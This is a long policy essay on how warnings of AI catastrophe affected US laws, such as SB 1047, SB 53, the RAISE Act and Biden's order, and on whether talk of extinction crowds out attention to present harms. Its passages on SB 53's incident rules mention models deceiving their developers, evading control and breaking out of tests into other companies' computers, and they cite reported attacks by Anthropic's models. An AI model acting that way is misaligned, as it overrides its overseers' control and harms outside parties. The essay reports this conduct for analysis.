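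Developers of such models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and how it performed in red-teaming (tests in which people try to make a system do harm). Until the department wrote its own definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if they learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* describes these duties as mandatory risk mitigation. This overstates them, because the order required a company to report its test results but did not stop it from releasing a model that had done badly.

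Few companies had anything to report at first. Even the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released nine months later, would have fallen well below the general threshold.

Most of the order dealt with other matters. Biden told agencies to examine AI's role in hiring, tenant screening, welfare benefits and criminal sentencing, to protect patients' and consumers' privacy, and to work out how to label AI-generated content. The provisions on workers covered job losses, worse working conditions and surveillance by employers. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* compared the order with company policies and other governments' rules and found these labour risks only in the order.

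### What prompted the order

The order's sections on present harms originated in the "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", which Biden's science advisers had published a year earlier, before ChatGPT was released. The Blueprint covered discrimination, privacy and the right to an explanation, and the order put some of its ideas into effect. The order also drew on a voluntary framework that the government's standards institute had published in January 2023.

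The blueprint had no reporting rule for very large models, so that idea came later. Biden's aides met the heads of the leading AI companies in May 2023, before the extinction statement, and in July seven companies promised to test their models for biological and cyber risks. The order turned part of that promise into a legal duty. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who oversaw the work, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen AI-generated pictures of himself and a cloned voice, and had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been worried, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. But Reed was promoting the order, and the companies were already negotiating their promises by the time the film came out.

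Better evidence comes from the think tank RAND, which Politico reported in December 2023 had helped to shape the reporting rules. In a recording Politico obtained, a RAND researcher told colleagues that the National Security Council and two departments were deeply concerned about catastrophic risk from future AI and had asked for analyses. Because the researcher was speaking privately and gave the officials' reason, the recording is, by the standards of process tracing, close to conclusive evidence that fear of catastrophe lay behind the rules. But it doesn't show where the officials got that fear. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year, so the money that followed the 2015 letter may have mattered at least as much as the headlines of 2023.

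Without any public warnings, Biden would probably still have signed an order on AI, since ChatGPT had made one politically attractive and his staff already had a blueprint. The order might well have required some reporting from AI companies, given what national security officials wanted. The warnings probably made it easier to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to compel companies to report.

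### Revocation

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duties about a year after the Commerce Department began collecting reports. The department had proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but the rule never took effect.

The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised the repeal on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing Ideas". That sounds more like an objection to the sections on civil rights than to the section on bioweapons. Biden's staff had put everything into one document, which made it easy for a successor to repeal all of it at once. Some of the concern about AI risk outlasted the order. Trump's AI plan of July 2025 recommended research on how to interpret and control AI systems, and a Republican congressman, Nathaniel Moran, has cited the plan in asking for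 more such research.

The figure of 10²⁶ operations also survived, because state legislators had copied it.

### Three state bills

Two states have legislated specifically against catastrophe, California after a failed first attempt. The table compares the three texts as legislators passed them.

| | SB 1047, California (vetoed September 2024) | SB 53, California (signed September 2025) | RAISE Act, New York (passed June 2025) |
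|---|---|---|---|
| Term for the danger | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk | Critical harm |
| Deaths or injuries | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 50 people | 100 people or more |
| Or damage of | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train |
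| Release despite unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Forbidden |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million |

All three cover AI that helps somebody make weapons of mass destruction, and AI that, with little or no human supervision, does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. SB 53 adds a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. California's legislators wrote loss of control into the definition, whereas the EU put it in a recital and left the rest to a voluntary code.

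SB 1047 was the most demanding measure. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down completely and undergo a yearly outside audit. SB 53 relies mainly on public disclosure. Developers must publish safety information before releasing a model and must not punish staff who report dangers. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

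Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both Californian bills. SB 1047 had three sponsors, the Californian term for outside groups that promote a bill: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security California Action, which works on economic inequality. Wiener published an outline of the bill in September 2023, less than four months after the statement and before Biden's order. No other American measure has so direct a link to a public warning. This organisational link shows that people who issued the warning also worked on the bill, but it doesn't show that the warning persuaded the legislators who voted for it.

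Two Democrats, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, wrote New York's bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after they agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and cut the penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In return, the legislators kept the 72-hour deadline and gained a new office to supervise developers. Hochul said New York was building on California's law to create a common standard while the federal government lagged behind.

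Most state AI laws deal with different subjects from SB 53 and the RAISE Act, such as chatbots that give mental health advice, faked images and biased decisions. States enacted 150 AI laws in 2025, by Stanford HAI's count, up from fewer than ten in 2020.

### Between the veto and the signature

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. In his veto message, he objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a model's most basic functions, even if nobody used the model in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

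Newsom's main objection to SB 1047, that it ignored small models, also applied to SB 53, so it can't explain why he signed the later bill. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and puts its heaviest duties on companies above a revenue limit, but it requires less of the developers of large models. Wiener dropped the shutdown requirement, the outside audits and the ban on unreasonable risk, and a company that violated SB 53 would face a far smaller penalty. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047, as had several Democratic members of Congress. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only lukewarm support after Wiener weakened it, endorsed SB 53.

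On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that a group of academics would advise him. In June 2025 they warned of "irreversible harms" from AI and proposed rules on transparency and whistleblowers. Wiener rewrote SB 53 to match their proposals, and it is hard for a governor to veto a bill that follows a report he commissioned. Federal policy mattered too. In 2024 Newsom could say that federal rules were on the way, but by September 2025 Trump had revoked Biden's order, and signing the bill let Newsom present himself as filling the gap left by the federal government.

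Models had improved in the meantime, which may have made the academics' warnings more persuasive, though public warnings had not obviously grown louder. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies had urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, but he vetoed it. The warnings helped get a bill to him twice, and the contents of the bill seem to have decided whether he signed it.

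### Compliance in 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The leading developers published the required plans, which required little change because most had already adopted similar policies voluntarily. The law's main effect is to let California's attorney general sue a company that breaks its published promises.

The first public dispute came within six weeks. Fortune reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's plan required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that this one could not. Companies write their own plans, and OpenAI admitted that the wording of its plan was ambiguous.

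No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public since then. Outsiders also can't tell how many incidents companies have reported, because the state's first summary isn't due until January 2027. The RAISE Act takes effect that month.

The hacking incidents that prompted Casar's letter show how narrow SB 53's reporting duty is. The law requires companies to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three apply only after harm from a catastrophic risk has occurred or somebody has been hurt or killed. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If a model breaks out of a test and into another company's computers without injuring anybody, the incident may meet none of these definitions. According to Casar's letter, Anthropic did not notice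 its models' attacks for months, so it could not have reported them during that time.

A $1 million penalty is also small. For a company just above the revenue limit, it would be at most 0.2% of a year's sales, while the EU can fine developers 3% or more.

### The federal effort to override the states

Companies and their allies in Washington have tried to stop such laws through pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. There is a reasonable case for this, since a model works the same way in every state, a small company can't easily follow 50 sets of rules, and national security agencies know more about bioweapons than a state attorney general does. Critics reply that Congress has offered to remove the state rules without replacing them.

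In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. American Edge Project, a campaign group that Meta funds, announced a seven-figure advertising campaign for the moratorium, according to Transformer. Republican opponents of the moratorium included Senators Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, and Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Hawley has warned about powerful AI, but the opponents talked mostly about states' rights, children and musicians' voices, so the vote is poor evidence that senators feared a catastrophe.

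The idea returned in a narrower form at a House hearing that September. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described several options, including overriding only certain kinds of state law, such as rules on frontier models or biased algorithms (Akin, *AI Hearings*, 2025).

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list those it considered too burdensome. The order also made some federal funding depend on states limiting their regulation of AI. It exempted state laws on child safety, data centres and states' own purchases of AI, but not laws on catastrophic risk. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 still took effect three weeks later.

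### Campaign money

In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The organisers wanted a single, light set of national rules, and they chose Bores as their first target when he ran for Congress because of the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own super PACs. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

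Leading the Future started with more money than Britain's AI Security Institute spends in a year. It probably also influences politicians it doesn't oppose, because legislators in other states who are thinking of copying the RAISE Act can see what happened to its author.

### The charge of a manufactured concern

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to Germany's liberal party, argues in *The Discourse on Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that the debate "did not arise organically". In its account, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried spent hundreds of millions of dollars on organisations that then influenced research, public opinion and politicians, and SB 1047 is perhaps the best example of that influence.

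The claims about funding are largely right. Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety and RAND, and it paid for a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices. Without that money, fewer people would have been able to draft a bill like SB 1047, and it might not have been written at all.

The claim that donors "manufactured" the fear is stronger, because it implies that few people would otherwise have had it. Bostrom, Hinton and Altman did not become worried because of grants, and Holden Karnofsky, who directed much of the money, had been a sceptic himself. Donors also did not decide the votes in Sacramento, where large majorities passed SB 1047 despite opposition from some of the state's richest companies. The money seems to have turned a belief that some experts already held into a professional lobby. Most causes that succeed in Washington have one, including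 the campaign for pre-emption.

### Whether warnings provoked resistance

Some opponents of regulation have reacted directly to the warnings. In February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In October, after an Anthropic co-founder published an essay about his fear of AI, Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused the company of "fear-mongering" to get rules that would suit it. Sacks then helped produce the December order against state laws. In September 2026, BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reported growing support for regulation after the latest warnings. But Republicans were questioning the motives behind the warnings, according to Prior's *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026), or dismissing them as a money grab, according to Raw Story's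 *'I'm not buying it'* (2026).

The warnings can explain only part of the opposition to AI rules, because the House had voted for a moratorium on state AI laws five months before Sacks's complaint. The moratorium would have covered laws on deepfakes and hiring as well as on catastrophe. Companies had also fought Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which had nothing to do with extinction. They would have resisted most costly rules whatever the reason for them, and competition with China gave them an argument that persuaded people in both parties.

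Warnings may have weakened the case for regulation when they described AI as both extremely dangerous and impossible to stop, since that can leave a legislator with little to do. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often described AI as inevitable; one from Nvidia said that the genie was "already out of the bottle". According to the study, this led Blumenthal to conclude that Congress would not pass a law to slow AI down.

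The warnings probably provoked some resistance, mainly by leading to SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, which gave investors something specific to fight. Without those bills, there might have been no super PAC, or a smaller one that spent its money on other rules. Voters don't seem to have joined that resistance. *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported strong support in both parties in July 2026 for a federal AI agency and a government test for AI developers. Few people oppose safety tests when a pollster asks about them, so the poll is weak evidence of how they would vote, but a public backlash against the warnings should have lowered that support.

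## Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

Many critics of the warnings want stricter rules for AI. They object that talk of catastrophe leaves less money, attention and legislation for the harms AI already causes. This worry, known as the distraction hypothesis, predates the letters of 2023. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* describes interviews from 2022 in which some experts thought that stories about superintelligence, though important, might distract the public from more urgent problems.

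The complaint became much more common after the pause letter and the extinction statement. In June 2023 Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging app Signal, called the extinction story a "ghost story" that was drawing attention away from the problems regulation needed to solve. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in Scientific American for a focus on real harms and for policy based on relevant research. They complained that too many AI publications came from corporate laboratories. In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, warned that prioritizing hypothetical harms over existing ones shifts resources and legislators' attention.

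Few of the critics explained how talk of extinction would distract from present harms. Blake Richards and three colleagues did, in an essay for the magazine Noema. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about what deserves it. But talk of extinction might draw attention away from other subjects, such as climate change or football, rather than from AI's present harms. A frightening warning might also lead people to look harder at AI in general, including its present harms.

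Swoboda and colleagues break the hypothesis into questions that a critic would have to answer: whether the alleged effect exists, whether the warnings caused it, and whether it takes anything away from present harms. The answers may differ between individuals, who can worry about catastrophe and present harms at once, and institutions, which have limited money and time.

### Catastrophe as an industry strategy

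A recent version of the hypothesis treats the distraction as deliberate. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead talk up a future catastrophe, which makes present harms look small and lets the companies claim that only they can control what they have built. The nuclear industry, by contrast, always played down the risk of disaster.

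Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly the order of events. In early 2023, European politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and false information. Executives including Elon Musk then called for a pause, but none of them observed it. By September, Ursula von der Leyen was quoting the extinction statement and, seconds later, praising the voluntary rules that American companies had helped to design. Kayser-Bril adds that earlier official documents, such as American ones from 2016, did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI.

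Some of this account is inaccurate. The White House's main report on AI in 2016, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, did mention that superintelligent machines might cause human extinction, but advised that this concern should have little effect on current policy. Kayser-Bril also writes that von der Leyen pushed to water down the AI Act a few months after her speech, but the Commission proposed its package of delays in November 2025, more than two years later. If the companies were following this strategy, it went badly at first, because the final Act kept its rules on hiring and credit and added duties for developers of the largest models.

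The motive is hard to establish too. Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever wrote privately about the dangers of AI in 2015 and 2016, when there was hardly any AI regulation to deflect, so they probably believed what they later said in public. They could still have found the belief useful. OpenAI's agreements with staff seem to have restricted discussion of all harms, and Swoboda and colleagues take this as a sign that the company wanted less criticism of every kind. But they accept that a warning could distract people if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that don't exist yet and explicitly plays down current harms. The pause letter doesn't fit that description, since its questions about propaganda and lost jobs come before any mention of losing control of civilisation.

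### Three experiments with headlines

The best evidence on individuals comes from three online experiments with 10,800 participants, which the Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran one in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, one in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and one in June with 4,800 Americans. They published their hypotheses and analysis plans before each experiment.

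Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about present dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that what the groups read would differ in subject but not in style.

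Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits in up to three ways: whether AI was capable of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings.

| Belief | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Corrected P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
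| AI can cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI can cause existential harm | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI can cause present harms | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI can cause present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Present harms are likely | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Present harms are likely | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
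| Present harms would matter | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Present harms would matter | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about three or four would look significant by chance even if all were false.

Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Most of their ratings of present harms also rose slightly, and in February the rise was statistically significant. These ratings should have fallen if the distraction hypothesis were true of individuals. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely.

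The exception is the May experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. After correction, this narrowly misses the threshold for statistical significance. The June experiment did not reproduce it, and deserves more weight because it was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one picked at random.

There can be a small effect even when a result isn't statistically significant. June's estimate of +0.11 and its uncorrected P value of 0.45 imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.18 to +0.40, so a fall of more than a fifth of a point is unlikely on that evidence. The plain average of May and June is about −0.15, which is tiny on a ten-point scale but in the direction the critics predicted. "Do not distract" is therefore slightly too strong for this measure. Hoes was more careful in the University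 of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks did not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

Any bias among the researchers was probably against the warnings. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that Hoes announced the result on social media by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom".

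The experiments have limits that more participants wouldn't fix. Five headlines take a minute or two to read, and people who have read one batch may respond differently from those who see such stories every week for years. By 2024 all four groups, including the control group, had also lived through a year of public warnings. If the coverage of 2023 had already distracted people from present harms, comparing the groups would not show it.

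Participants using rating scales also don't have to choose between concerns, because they can give both extinction and biased software ten out of ten. A harder test would have them divide a fixed budget between the two. Hoes and Gilardi came closer to this by having participants rank risks and offering them a petition on responsible AI, but the main text of their article gives no effect sizes for either.

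### Searches and followers after spring 2023

Late in 2023 a researcher in AI governance looked for signs of distraction outside the laboratory. He or she worked closer to the safety side of the debate, and said so. One test used Google searches from January 2022 onwards and assumed this causal model:

```
interest in AI generally      →  interest in existential risk
interest in AI generally      →  interest in a present harm
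interest in existential risk  →  interest in a present harm
```

General interest in AI affects attention both to existential risk and to the 14 topics, campaigners and organisations studied, so the researcher adjusted for it when estimating the link between existential risk and each of them. The estimates are in standard deviations, which measure how much each series normally varies. A rise of 0.3 standard deviations would take a topic from an average week to one busier than about 62% of weeks.

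| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | 95% interval | Change in searches after the spring 2023 warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |

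The interval includes zero for ten of the 14. Of the other four, copyright and AI ethics apparently lost searches to existential risk, while the Algorithmic Justice League and Bender gained them. Bender and the league may have gained because journalists who cover a warning of extinction like to quote somebody who disagrees with it. Searches for copyright and AI ethics still rose a lot overall, so if existential risk took attention from them, something else more than offset the loss.

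The researcher called this weak evidence and accepted that the causal model was wrong because it left out likely confounders. The model is valid only if nothing besides general interest in AI drives searches for both existential risk and the other topic, but a new AI model or a much-discussed lawsuit could easily do that. "Copyright" is also a poor search term, because most people who type it aren't thinking about AI.

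The same researcher found that campaigners on present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the spring of 2023 as before. Whittaker, Bender and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who writes about exaggerated claims for AI, each had a sudden jump. The campaigners' audience therefore didn't collapse, but the follower counts can't show that the warnings enlarged it, because growing interest in AI was bringing followers to nearly everyone who wrote about it.

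### Money for work on present harms

Grants are a better test for institutions, because a dollar that a foundation gives to one cause can't go to another. The researcher listed awards from two large American funders, the Ford and MacArthur foundations, to the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded. Dividing each award by the number of years it covers makes the awards easier to compare.

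| Funder and recipient | Awarded in 2021, per year | Awarded in 2023, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, Algorithmic Justice League | $0.11m | $0.44m |
| Ford, AI for the People | $0.30m | None listed |
| Ford, DAIR | $0.33m | $0.55m |
| MacArthur, Algorithmic Justice League | None listed | $0.25m |
| MacArthur, AI for the People | $0.10m | $0.18m |
| MacArthur, DAIR | $0.50m | None listed |
| Total | About $1.3m | About $1.4m |

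The total hardly changed. Ford made two impressive renewals in August 2023, after the warnings, but two of the 2021 grants have no listed successor. The table treats Ford's 2021 grant to AI for the People as lasting one year, though Ford gave no duration. The researcher acknowledged that foundations take months to decide on a grant and longer to change priorities, and that MacArthur might have made its 2023 awards before the warnings. These figures count against a sudden loss of funding in 2023, but a slower decline would not have appeared yet.

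Later commitments make a decline look unlikely. On 1 November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms and AI in the public interest, but gave no time frame. In October 2025 ten foundations, again including Ford and MacArthur, launched Humanity AI, a plan to spend $500 million over five years on AI's effects on democracy, work, education, culture and security. The foundations might have spent some of that money on AI anyway. Nobody appears to have published a newer tally of grants to the three organisations in the table.

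Coefficient Giving's planned $1 billion for catastrophic risks in 2026 is ten times Humanity AI's yearly average, but the money comes from different donors, so the gap doesn't show that one cause has crowded out the other. In 2015 Open Philanthropy weighed AI against other possible catastrophes, so without the warnings about AI, little of its money would probably have gone to organisations like the Algorithmic Justice League. Talk of catastrophe would draw funding away from present harms only if donors such as Ford changed their minds, and so far they have been spending more.

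### Officials' time

The evidence for crowding out is stronger for governments. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers had explained in advance that they were not dismissing bias or misinformation, but thought existing international talks and national governments could handle them better. This is reasonable for a summit, since international meetings tend to focus on global problems and leave others to national or local governments. Still, heads of government rarely hold summits on AI, and those who came to Bletchley spent most of their time there on catastrophe.

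The EU's code of practice is the clearest case of officials ranking catastrophe above present harms. Its drafters required companies to assess the risk of loss of control but made assessing some risks to fundamental rights optional. The EU's duties on systemic risk also took effect before its rules on hiring software. The critics predicted roughly this outcome, although the delay to the hiring rules seems to have had little to do with warnings of catastrophe.

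Talk of catastrophe seems to have distracted American legislators less. Between June and November 2023, at the height of the publicity, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference, and Biden's executive order dealt with bias and fraud as well as catastrophe. Most state AI laws since then have also dealt with present harms.

Some campaigners no longer treat catastrophic risk and present harms as rival causes. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a march in London in February 2026 that PauseAI organised with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with existing harms. About 300 people came, half from each side. The think tank IPPR sees a wider British coalition forming around extreme risks, copyright and children's safety. Both examples are evidence against a strict competition for supporters, though the march was small.

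### Whether warnings move people to act

The experiments suggest that warnings of extinction are rather ineffective at recruiting activists, so they probably don't draw many away from other causes.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, published a randomised trial in March 2026. Its researchers had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to do something about them. On an index where the most mobilising harm scored 100, the results included:

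- environmental damage: 100
- job losses: 58
- harm to relationships: 38
- human extinction: 14, the lowest score

By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, so some of them did more than answer survey questions. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act when the harm seemed to be happening now or threatened others they felt responsible for. These explanations are less certain than the ranking itself, because the study randomly assigned what people read but not how angry they were.

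The organisation admitted in its Manifund funding application, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that messages which work in an experiment may fail outside it. Its founder worked for the climate campaign Extinction Rebellion, and the Climate Emergency Fund is among its donors, which may be a reason to question a result that puts the environment first. But the researchers registered their design in advance, and American evidence supports the low score for extinction.

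In a message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, existential risk came last of six themes. Respondents chose among messages in 15 rounds, seeing each message about three times. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect an AI takeover with their own lives. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. Jobs did best of the six themes, but focus groups gave a reason for caution about it too. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

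Warnings of catastrophe can still move opinion in the direction campaigners want, even if stories about power stations or children would move more people to act. An experiment compared a control message with messages about existential and catastrophic risk that appealed to fear, hope or both. All three kinds of appeal increased support for regulating AI. Appeals to hope increased it most, partly by persuading people that regulation could work, while appeals to fear had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause.

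Studies without a control group report larger effects and deserve less trust. In a small pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risk. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned and 80% more supportive of federal regulation. But they were reporting their own change of mind right after reading something designed to change it, and many people in that position will give the answer they think is wanted.

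The survey at Harvard in March 2026 at least used the same questions before and after the event. Nate Soares, who heads MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk on why advanced AI could kill everyone, then spent about 35 minutes answering a physicist's questions and objections. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote.

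That 20-point jump is partly an artefact, because people chose from seven ranges and the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The average rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Newcomers moved most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. People who have just listened to a speaker may also feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. The survey had no question about whether anyone planned to act, for example by writing to a politician.

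### Concern without salience

Many people believe AI could end humanity but don't treat it as a top political issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Some 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

Only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI among their top two issues, while 25% thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that highly. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction ranked AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 in 73). These figures are approximate because of rounding, but expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to whether people cared about AI as a political issue.

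One explanation is that the belief is shallow, since a respondent who has never thought about the question can still tell a pollster that extinction is "likely". When researchers asked British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction within a century, without suggesting any, only 9% mentioned AI, against 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons. In July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with the extinction statement's wording that AI should be a global priority, but agreeing was easy because they didn't have to say what should become less of a priority.

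People may also believe the danger is real but see nothing they can do about it, or put rent and healthcare first because those costs are more immediate. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, compared AI with abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court did it. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that AI would matter to voters only after a crisis.

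Salience matters because politicians can safely ignore opinions that don't decide votes. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared policy outcomes on nearly 1,800 American questions with what different groups wanted. They found that average citizens had almost no independent influence, whereas organised interests and the rich had substantial influence. The questions came from national opinion surveys and mostly concerned fairly prominent issues, so the public may have even less influence on a less salient issue like AI. A company with lobbyists may therefore have more influence than a large majority in a poll, and a super PAC can attack a legislator over an AI law without much fear that voters will defend the law.

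The distraction hypothesis is less plausible for voters, because AI as a whole was barely a public priority before September 2026. Until then, concern about extinction could hardly have displaced concern about biased algorithms. In the five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues used, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

The main exception is local opposition to data centres. By 2026 more than 800 American community groups were organising against them, and in May seven in ten Americans told Gallup they opposed having one nearby. A petition in one small Pennsylvania town stopped a project after collecting over 1,800 signatures, six times the number of people who marched in London that winter. Signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, so the comparison overstates the petitioners' commitment, but they also had a particular building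 to oppose and a local council that could refuse it.

### Opinion before September 2026

Long-running polls show when Americans became more worried about AI but give little evidence of why. The Pew Research Center asks whether people feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who felt more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then jumped to 52% in August 2023. It was 51% in 2024 and 50% in June 2025. Between the December 2022 and August 2023 surveys, ChatGPT spread around the world, OpenAI released GPT-4, and campaigners published both of the famous warnings of spring 2023, so the data can't separate their effects. The warnings continued for the next two years, but the share did not rise further.

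In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. In the last year, the share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%, and the share expecting AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade rose from 73% to 79%.

Young adults changed their minds most. Among those aged 18 to 29, 47% now think AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024, and the share expecting job losses rose by 13 points in one year. The job market seems a likelier cause than talk of extinction, which was also common in 2024, when young people were least worried. Years of such talk did not stop them from worrying about work.

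Concern about losing control of AI is harder to track. Trippenbach and colleagues describe it as steady, at around 60% in various polls. According to another reading of one of those polls, the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey, it fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Gaps this large usually mean that the questions differed. Unless pollsters repeat a question word for word, nobody can say whether the warnings before September 2026 had made people more afraid of losing control.

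## The warnings of September 2026 as a test

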